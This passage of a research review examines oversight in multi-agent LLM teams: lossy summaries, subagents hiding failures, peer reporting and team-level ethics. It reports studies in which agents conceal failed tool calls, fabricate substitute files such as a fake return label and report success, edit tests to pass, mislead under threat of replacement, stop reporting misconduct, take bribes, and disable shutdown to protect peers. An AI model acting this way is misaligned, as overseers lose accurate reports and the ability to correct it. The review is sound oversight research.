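Many of the tasks were short questions or small programs with a known answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has validated matching structures to tasks on long software projects, where files persist, tests are expensive and agents' edits can conflict. A faulty agent in such a project could leave an error in a shared file that other agents build on for days.

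## How much of what subordinates do reaches the top?

A coordinator can correct a subagent's mistake only after detecting it, and its information about the subagent's work usually comes from a short report. The subagent may leave the mistake out of that report, or the coordinator may leave it out of its own report to the level above. Recent experiments have measured both kinds of omission.

### What a coordinator receives

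A subagent may open dozens of files, run commands that fail and change its approach several times. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, only its final message returns to the agent that launched it, which may summarize it further in its own answer. OpenAI's Codex also returns summaries. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a model can become less reliable when logs and exploration notes fill its conversation.

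Several things can drop out at this point:

- failed steps, such as a tool error or a test that did not pass
- substitutions, such as using a different file from the one requested
- limits on a finding, such as a small sample
- alternatives the subagent considered and rejected
- actions that nobody asked for

The full record still exists. Codex users can open and read a subagent's thread, and Anthropic's software labels the messages from inside each subagent so that an application can collect them.

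The coordinator then has to combine the reports, usually by having a language model summarize them. Zhang's survey calls this method "lossy and uncalibrated" and finds no system that explicitly tracks how uncertain each subagent's claims are.

### Summaries of summaries

Some information disappears even when every agent tries to pass on what it knows. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents work out the hidden rules of 56 small text-based worlds. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

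Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could also read the full record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. The length limit was not the main problem, since 300 characters were enough to state all the rules of a world. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little.

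A middle coordinator that summarizes its workers' summaries is in a similar position to Liu's agents, although those agents passed work to successors rather than superiors. Consulting the workers' records would probably reduce the loss, but reading all of them would bring back the problem summaries were meant to solve.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes between information lost in messages and mistakes agents make in using the information they receive. It finds that agents can struggle to use messages even when they contain everything the agents need.

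### Weighing, checking and relaying

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what senior agents do with material from their subordinates. Their benchmark, RI-Bench (for "role integrity"), uses real cases from three institutions that give the senior role a duty toward this material. The researchers prepared the subordinates' material in advance so they could change parts of it without changing the case. Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 runs, and the agents could open all the case files.

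Each model worked under two sets of instructions. One gave only its role and task, and the other also listed the role's duties. The table shows the average failure rate, with the range across models in brackets.

| Setting and duty | What the researchers planted | Failure | Role only | Duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: weigh arguments, not votes | Three vague reviews against the paper's real outcome and one specific review for it | Final decision follows the three | 48% (20–71%) | 28% (19–36%) |
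| US Supreme Court: check lawyers' claims | A false procedural fact in one side's argument | Ruling repeats it as fact | 3% (0–7%) | 3% (0–7%) |
| UK parliamentary inquiry: relay evidence with its limits | Two limitations on each of two witnesses' claims | Report cites a claim without either limitation | 47% (20–65%) | 33% (20–61%) |

The lawyer's planted error reached only 111 of 3,832 court rulings, or 2.9 percent. The correct fact was in the case record, and the models may also have remembered these well-known cases. Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the lawyer's error. Only 9 percent named and rejected it, rising to 25 percent when the instructions listed the judge's duties. If a superior corrects a false report without saying so, an overseer who sees only the correct answer can't tell that a subordinate is unreliable.

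The peer-review result is harder to interpret because following a majority can be reasonable. When the detailed reviews were on the majority's side and supported the paper's real outcome, the agents agreed with the majority 99 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues had the agents judge each paper without any reviews, the agents disagreed with the real outcome 31 percent of the time, so the vague majority accounted for about 17 percentage points of the 48 percent. This effect ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3, and it disappeared on average when the instructions listed the duties.

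Removing the reviewers' numerical scores barely changed the results, so the reviews influenced the agents through their arguments. When two specific reviews opposed two vague ones, the agents tended to side with the specific reviews, whichever position those took. But larger majorities had more influence. In a smaller test, four models followed a vague majority of two to one in 28 percent of decisions and a vague majority of four to one in 62 percent.

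It is unclear whether the lone specific reviewer should have won. In a pilot check of four papers, two human experts found that reviewer's individual points more accurate but mostly judged the majority's side better grounded overall.

Listing the duties also lowered the agents' agreement with the well-argued majority from 99 to 91 percent, so they became more independent in general, not only more discerning. In the parliamentary setting, they cited more claims as well as keeping more limitations. Among claims they cited under both sets of instructions, the loss of limitations still fell from 46 to 33 percent, so citing different claims doesn't fully explain the improvement. The absolute rates are less certain, because three human readers put the loss in a sample of reports at anywhere from 14 to 85 percent, depending on how strictly they judged whether a limitation had survived.

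### A second tier that agrees with the first

The peer-review setting had two senior tiers. An area chair read the paper and reviews and recommended a decision. A program chair then read the paper, the reviews and the recommendation, and made the final decision. In the runs with a vague majority and no listed duties, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases.

Even if all 11 disagreements were corrections, the second tier would have reduced the rate of following the vague majority only from 49.6 to 48.4 percent. The correlation between the two tiers' verdicts was about 0.98, and at 1 a second approver adds no protection. When program chairs were told to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, they disagreed in 48 of 939 cases. One model, Qwen3.5, accounted for 28 of those.

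Such high agreement doesn't prove that the program chair deferred to the area chair. Both had the same evidence and apparently ran on the same model, so the program chair might have reached the same decision alone. Having the program chair decide before seeing the recommendation would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

A second tier gives little protection if its agent defers to the first agent or makes the same mistakes. The designer can address deference by withholding the first agent's recommendation until the second has decided. If the agents make the same mistakes, the second needs a different model or different evidence. Without one of these changes, another layer may do little checking while adding one more summary between the workers and the top.

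### Subagents that conceal failure

The witnesses in RI-Bench stated their limitations openly, but the senior agent dropped those limitations. Subordinates can also hide problems. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) defines "upward deception" as a final report that makes a task look successful when the record of the agent's steps shows that the agent failed. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

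Guo and colleagues gave 11 now-outdated models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that should have prevented the models from doing what the user asked.

| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Not reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file lacks the needed information | Not reporting the gap | 76% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
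| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file and not reporting the failure | 54% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | About 60% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

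In the two download tasks, agents also created a fake version of the missing file, in 22 percent of runs on one task and about 45 percent on the other. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but usually labeled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

The superior in these experiments was a user, but a coordinator that sees only the final report is in much the same position. Two changes to the instructions made a large difference in follow-up tests with three of the models. The first was to remove the requirement, found in many tasks, to answer in a fixed format such as a choice between options. This reduced the share of unreported failures from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent. Coordinators often request reports in a fixed format to make them easy to combine, but a format with no place for "I could not do this" may encourage concealment. The second change was to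 tell agents not to guess and to report any problems, which lowered the deception rate in the file-reading tasks from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent.

Some newer models do much better, at least in some tests. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' reports on everyday tasks with records of what the agents had done. The judging model clearly classified none of Claude Opus 5's reports and few of GPT-6 Astra's as deceptive, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most deceptive reports. In one task, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own "return label" file under the original name, emailed that and reported success. It scored higher for task completion than an agent that had admitted the problem, so a coordinator that judged its subagents by completed tasks would have preferred the dishonest one.

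In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found far more deception by some of the same models. They ran each task in a neutral version and in one with an added inducement, such as a threat of replacement or a gap in checking. When tools failed, Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 9 percent of neutral runs and 36 percent of induced ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2 and 37 percent. On long tasks, Opus 5's rates were 58 percent in neutral runs and 83 percent in induced ones. So a model can look completely honest on one benchmark and deceptive most of the time on another, depending on the tasks and on what the judge counts as deception.

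Neither benchmark measures how often agents deceive in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, according to OpenAI, in about 1 in 400 of its employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This category includes more than deception, but the figure may miss concealment that nobody noticed.

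### A manager's words and decisions

A manager's messages can also reveal little about its decisions. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, the manager wrote a review of each trader and divided 2.0 units of capital between them.

When the founder's instructions included consequences for poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85. But only 0.3 percent of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to a trader's capital, and the rate stayed below 1 percent at every level of pressure. An overseer searching the messages for such threats would have missed the change in how the manager divided the money.

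The manager understated its decisions more than it contradicted them. Both the tone and the change in capital had a clear direction in a fifth of reviews, and in those the two usually agreed. The evidence for the wider gap is also modest. Without the pressure level that had the largest effect, the increase falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

The traders could lie too, because the manager knew their positions only from their reports. They lied in 4 of 1,200 decisions when the manager controlled the capital, and in 23 of 1,200 when budgets followed a fixed rule based on what the traders had actually done. Only three of the four lies in the first case came before the manager divided the capital, which is too few to show whether lying helped the traders or whether the manager would have noticed more lies. The experiment also doesn't show why the traders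 were mostly honest. It may have been because they always had a true position to report, whereas the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests would have had to admit failure.

The traders withheld information more often than they lied. They withheld information that could have helped the firm in 47 decisions in one version and 63 in the other, but they withheld it from each other, not from the manager.

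### When the manager sends work back

A manager agent can send back a report that seems unreliable and ask for a better one. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this power improves the result. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Two teams with the same roles, models and data reported on each laptop. One team's manager could send work back up to twice, while the other's could only comment.

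Managers with the power to send work back used it in 32 of 43 runs. Compared with teams whose managers lacked that power, their teams processed 51.5 percent more text and took about a third longer. A panel of five language models nevertheless rated their reports slightly less useful (4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72) and less clear. Both kinds of team got nearly all the laptops' specifications right, so the managers had almost no factual errors to correct.

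The final reports from teams with the stronger manager contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than those from the other teams. The teams' first drafts were very similar, and the difference appeared during revision, when writers typically kept 88 percent of the previous draft and added qualifications.

The loss of quality is less certain than the added hedging. The five judges often scored the same report quite differently, and two human raters also disagreed. One preferred the report from the team with the weaker manager in 14 of 20 pairs, while the other did so in 7 of 19.

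The hedging may matter more to a reader at the top than the small difference in quality. The parliamentary chairs in RI-Bench dropped real limitations, while these writers added cautious wording without much new analysis, so hedging in a final report is a poor guide to how much doubt the subordinates had. Agachan and colleagues recommend sending work back when it fails a specific check, such as one for missing sections, rather than on the manager's general impression.

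### Leverage through omission

An agent that summarizes for others largely decides what they can act on. Across RI-Bench's parliamentary runs without listed duties, the committee chairs received 1,920 claims with limitations attached. They cited 877 of these claims in their final reports and kept at least one limitation on 467, about a quarter of all the claims they received. In 415 of the 960 reports, the chair cited the claim of one of the two opposing witnesses and left out the other's.

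A summary has to leave things out, so an overseer cannot forbid omissions. This gives a middle coordinator considerable influence over what the overseer believes, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, as the reviews before the Challenger launch showed.

Omissions are harder to find than false statements, because the reader has to go back to the material that was summarized instead of checking a particular claim against the record. An auditor who sees only the filed reports cannot do that. Misleading without lying also seems to be common. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Of the 135 that pursued the task, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected others without making any specific false claim.

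The experiments used ordinary models that nobody had deliberately made misaligned. Because such models leave out so much, a single omission is weak evidence that a coordinator is misaligned. A pattern across many reports is more informative. The parliamentary chairs left out limitations at similar rates for both sides, 49 percent for witnesses whose position matched the inquiry's recorded outcome and 44 percent for their opponents, which looks more like carelessness than bias. They cited the first group's claims somewhat more often, but this could be because those witnesses had better evidence. An overseer who finds a one-sided pattern would still need to check whether the evidence itself was one-sided.

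The subagents that supplied the material are well placed to notice what the coordinator's report leaves out, but in a star organization they never see that report. The operator could show each subagent how the coordinator presented that subagent's work and ask whether anything important is missing. The answers would have to bypass the coordinator, which could otherwise leave them out too.

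## Do agents of equal rank catch and report one another?

The main safety argument for flat teams is that a misaligned agent has many potential witnesses, such as the eight other agents in a group of nine that shares a channel. A witness helps only if it notices the behavior, recognizes it as misconduct, and then reports it or acts on it.

Suppose a witness has a 50 percent chance of getting through each of these three steps. A single witness then produces a report 12.5 percent of the time, and eight independent witnesses produce at least one report 66 percent of the time. Having more witnesses can make up for the unreliability of each one, but only if they fail independently. If all eight run on a model that never reports its peers, none of them will produce a report.

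### A peer that admits to cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) studied how agents respond when a teammate openly admits to cheating. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Each of the three had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, for example by wrongly treating 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by writing code that gave the wrong answer for the input in the contradictory test. The instructions added pressure by saying that three earlier attempts had failed.

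After all three agents had run their tests, the scripted peer in a third of the teams posted in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone does. In another third, it posted that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it posted nothing. The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

| Model | Cheated (silent peer) | Cheated (honest peer) | Cheated (cheating peer) | Read the peer's message | Reported the cheating peer |
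|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 90–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% | At most 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | At most 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | At most 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% | At most 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% | At most 20% |
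| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% | 79% | 30% |

The cheating peer raised the overall cheating rate from 62.9 to 66.2 percent, and the honest peer lowered it to 55.7 percent. Both effects were statistically significant. They look small because several models always or never cheated, but DeepSeek cheated more than twice as often with the cheating peer as with the honest one.

Some witnesses noticed the misconduct but mistook the peer's confession for permission. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal practice after the peer confessed, compared with 3.4 percent when the peer was silent. One called it "the team norm".

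Agents mentioned the peer's cheating in their final report to the user 31.0 percent of the time when they expected an auditor and 29.0 percent otherwise. This difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053, against a required 0.025). Reporting varied far more by model. Based on the percentages, 108 of the 120 Claude agents (90 percent) reported the cheating, compared with 18 of the 300 agents running on other models (6 percent).

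Eight independent witnesses that each report 6 percent of the time would produce at least one report in 39 percent of cases, far fewer than a single witness that reports 90 percent of the time. Peer oversight therefore seems to depend more on the model than on how many witnesses the structure provides, although Ozer and colleagues tested only one team structure and so did not compare the two directly.

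These rates may also be optimistic, because a misaligned agent is unlikely to announce what it has done. Even when the chat contained a confession, no GPT-5.6 Sol agent read it, because these agents submitted their work as soon as their tests passed.

Agents that saw a peer cheat hardly ever confronted it. In the 140 teams with a cheating peer, only two agents, both running on Claude Opus, replied to the peer in the chat and urged it to tell its user. An overseer who read the chat but not the final reports would have missed nearly all of the witnesses' disapproval.

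### Refusing without reporting

An agent can recognize misconduct and refuse to join in, but tell nobody. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a model trained to work in organizations of up to nine agents, with every agent rewarded for the organization's overall result. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points during training.

In one scenario, engineer agents came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99 percent refused at every point in training. The share who also reported the matter to the regulator fell from 68 percent early on to between 36 and 38 percent, rose back to 68 percent, and ended at 53 percent. The difference between the start and the end was not statistically significant.

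Reporting fell more permanently in the other two scenarios. In one, groups of eight agents could take control from a human committee, and none did. Early in training, every group raised a concern with an independent inspector, but from the second test onward at most 7 percent of groups did. In the other, planted agents urged their colleagues to join a cyberattack. None of the colleagues joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 percent to between 0 and 3 percent. For most of training, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in nearly every run, so the agents had noticed the problem and judged it correctly.

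A safety test that measured only refusals would have found almost no change in this model. An agent that refuses avoids contributing to harm, but its misaligned peer can continue alone or look for another helper. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting outsiders, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### When peers can see misconduct but not stop it

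Making conduct visible to everyone can also make a group worse off. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five agents each received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew and was split equally among all five, so each contribution benefited the group, but the contributor got back less than it put in. One agent, the leader, could fine the other four, who were equals, so the groups were not completely flat.

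In some versions of the game, members could offer the leader payments. Corruption meant contributing little and paying the leader for lighter fines. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna and told only to maximize their own earnings fined non-contributors 7.7 points on average, but only 1.8 points when the non-contributor had offered a payment.

In half of the games, every agent could see all past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. The table shows how this disclosure changed the group's total earnings in games that allowed payments. The last column covers games in which one scripted agent never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

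| Model | Leader's instructions | No scripted agent | With the scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Maximize own earnings | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Maximize own and group earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Put group earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximize own earnings | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximize own and group earnings | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
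| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Put group earnings first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

Disclosure had mixed effects in groups without the scripted agent, but it significantly lowered earnings in five of the six cases with the agent. The GPT-5.6 Luna members could see that bribing the leader worked. Their own bribe offers grew at least ninefold, from a very low base, and they contributed less. The Claude Haiku members almost never offered bribes, but under two of the three kinds of leader they cut their contributions by 17 and 38 percent, apparently because they saw someone contribute nothing.

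The members could not fine the scripted agent or replace the leader. They could only carry on as before, contribute less, or start paying too. The result might be different if witnesses could report to someone with the power to intervene, but Baltaji and Varshney did not test this. They also disclosed everything at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage came from seeing the free rider or from seeing the leader's leniency.

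### Going along with the group

Misconduct is often less obvious than a confession or a public bribe, and how an agent judges it can depend on what its colleagues think. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how often 23 open-weight models gave up a correct answer after reading their peers' answers.

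| Peers' answers | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four peers, all wrong in the same way | 23% | 55% | 71% |

A lone misaligned agent influences its peers less than a unanimous group does. The greater danger is that an agent that correctly suspects a problem drops its suspicion because all the others seem satisfied. This is less likely when one other agent states the correct view, so the first agent to object may make it easier for others to object.

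The models in this test had to answer immediately, and agents that reason first may conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that reasoning reduced conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent in experiments with 12 other open-weight models.

Simply telling agents to trust themselves can also make them reject valid corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested made models 7.9 percentage points more likely to keep a correct general-knowledge answer, but 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when they were wrong. An agent trained or instructed this way might also dismiss a justified warning about a colleague. Reasoning improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves.

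*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) recommends that agents treat their peers' answers as claims to check rather than as votes. This is easiest when an agent can test the answers, as in programming.

### Would a mixture of models help?

Copies of one model tend to miss the same problems, so a team of different models may catch more. The evidence for this is strongest for ordinary errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on the right place on a screen. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while asking a different model exposed 14.

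The gain from mixing model families was smaller when models judged whether claims were true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions from one developer, with pairs from different families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

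Making two checkers more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. If each checker accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula for two screeners in series gives 9.8 percent of false claims getting past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each checker accept only 10 percent of false claims reduces it to 4.2 percent.

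The clicking task may have favored mixed models because there are many wrong places to click, so two models rarely make the same mistake. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will agree. Whether a colleague has misbehaved is often a yes-or-no question too, so mixing models may help less there than the clicking results suggest.

Adding more models also brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth as

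*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At those values, nine judges from one family would be worth 1.7 votes and nine from different families 2.4.

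Studies can also credit an improvement to using a different model as reviewer when it came from using a better one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in programs and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a strong model from another developer raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

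A team that mixes models may still conform. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents in teams mixing two small models gave in to their peers about as much as agents in single-model teams. When agents carry group labels, a correct dissenter can even make errors more likely. Soffer and colleagues found that an agent adopted a wrong answer 16.7 percent of the time when all the peers who gave it belonged to the agent's own group, and 21.4 percent of the time when one correct peer from another group was added. The groups included model families and meaningless colors. Reasoning removed most of these effects, and an operator could also leave model names off the agents' messages.

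Diversity could help with reporting in a simpler way, by making it more likely that at least one witness speaks up. If eight independent witnesses each report 6 percent of the time, the chance of at least one report is 39 percent. Replacing one of them with a witness that reports 90 percent of the time raises that chance to 94 percent. Ozer and colleagues recommend including agents with strong reporting behavior, but they have barely tested the idea. They ran 60 teams of mixed models and compared only their cheating rates, which were 72 percent with a cheating peer, 65 percent with an honest one and 60 percent with a silent one. There were too few teams, and the mix of models was too uneven, to draw firm conclusions.

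### Would a duty to report help?

None of the agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment were instructed to watch the others. On a related problem, Srinivasan and colleagues found that making one agent the safety lead raised a team's safety score by 26 percentage points, mostly because the team tested for, found and fixed harms more often. But that lead was responsible for the safety of the product, not for reporting misaligned agents.

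Agents may also be reluctant to report a peer if the consequences for that peer are serious. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight older models, and all of them acted to protect another model without being told to, for example by disabling a shutdown process. The cheating peer in Ozer and colleagues' experiment faced no threat of shutdown, so its teammates' reporting rates may not hold when a report leads to shutdown.

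A reporting system also lets misaligned agents cause harm by falsely reporting good ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated markets and a fishery in which half of the agents were misaligned and any agent could report another. When every reported agent was removed, false reports caused good agents to be removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones in two of the three simulations. These agents had a reason to lie because they were competitors, but a misaligned agent in a cooperative team might also want to discredit an agent that saw it misbehave.

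Having another model check each report improved the results in all 12 settings tested. Ye and Steinhardt also gave each agent a reliability score of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is its number of valid reports and *f* its number of false ones. An agent starts at 0.67, and three false reports lower its score to 0.33. To stop agents from offsetting false reports with occasional true ones, another version made each false report count more than the last. With a penalty factor of three, the same three false reports lower the score to 0.10. This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings.

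*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying agents a bounty for reports that an overseer verifies. Verification would limit the incentive to exaggerate that Holmstrom and Tirole described, but the proposed system is untested.

An operator can at least measure whether a model tends to report its peers before relying on it to do so. Such testing can be inexpensive. Ozer and colleagues spent $51.08 on model fees for all 420 of their main teams.

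## Can a team misbehave when none of its agents is misaligned?

A team of agents can produce a harmful result even when every member does its own job and none has a harmful aim. Agents can't catch this by reporting a peer, because no peer has done anything wrong. One explanation for such results is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s.

### Bystanders who wait for each other

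Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the recording of the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent among those who thought four others were.

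Darley and Latané suggested three reasons: the listeners shared the responsibility for helping, they shared any blame for not helping, and each could assume that someone else was already doing something. The third reason applies only when people don't know what the others are doing, and these students had no way to find out. Those who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

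A victim with more witnesses is not necessarily worse off. If five listeners each have an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 84 percent, almost the same as the chance that a lone listener helps. The larger group was slower, though. By the same calculation, a lone listener would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, and a group of five would almost never have done so.

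People also seem more likely to help in real emergencies that they can see. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and help was more likely when more people were present. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies.

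Agents working on separate parts of a product are more like the students than the people on the street. They often don't know what their colleagues are doing, and the harm may not be visible until somebody runs the finished product.

### The same tasks, alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one.

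Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, each inspired by a real case in which US authorities had penalized a company or other organization. The agents had roles such as research director and financial analyst, and exchanged emails until one wrote a proposal for the client. In the other two tasks, a manager and several coders built a program. One recommended news articles, some of them misinformation, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

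Each result received a business score and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. Language models scored the consulting proposals, using an ethics rubric based on Anthropic's constitution, a published description of how its Claude models should behave. For the programs, the ethics score measured how much misinformation they recommended or how many sepsis cases they missed.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, the client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans and had noticed that lower-income and minority borrowers were especially profitable. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed financial education instead, while a team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and encouraging them to refinance. On this task, single agents averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while teams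 averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, according to a blog post by Shen and colleagues.

The difference was partly due to single agents refusing more often, since a refusal receives the highest ethics score. Across the ten consulting jobs, excluding refusals reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. These raters were not ethicists, and only one rated each proposal.

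Shen and colleagues showed that a model's good behavior when it works alone may not carry over to a team. Their results do not show that perfectly aligned agents become misaligned in a team. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind have not established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### Lost constraints and ignored warnings

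Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two main causes, although they did not measure how much each contributed.

First, constraints can get lost when a manager splits a task. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimize the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. As a result, 88 percent of the 50 recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. The ranking would have made sense for a list of articles that moderators should check, so the second agent may have misunderstood what the list was for. A single agent that wrote both parts used a formula that ranked likely misinformation lower.

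The second cause is that concerns fail to spread. In another run of the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had developed a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. In the consulting teams, some agents objected to unethical plans, but others ignored their emails and then left the objectors out of later ones.

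The agents' helpfulness to each other added to the problem. When one agent proposed an unethical plan, other agents often added caveats instead of rejecting it. For example, the bank's proposal included a plan to document a business justification that regulators might accept.

### Whether the structure or the model matters more

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, including flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke (star) and random structures. The gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on the team's structure, though hierarchical and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

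Srinivasan and colleagues also compared a flat team of 11 agents with a hierarchical team of 12 on the consulting jobs. With Claude Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on the seven-point ethics scale, and the hierarchical team scored 0.95 points below. However, many of the single-agent runs had no score. In the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with the flat team 0.68 points below a single agent and the hierarchical team 0.51 points below. Both teams did worse than a single agent in both comparisons, but it is unclear which structure was better.

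In Shen and colleagues' software tasks with Opus 4.1, even teams of two had lower ethics scores than single agents. Teams of two, four and eight agents all scored in a similar range, roughly 0.75 to 0.85, compared with about 0.95 for single agents.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. The table shows the gap between the team's ethics score and the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

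| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting (ten jobs) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

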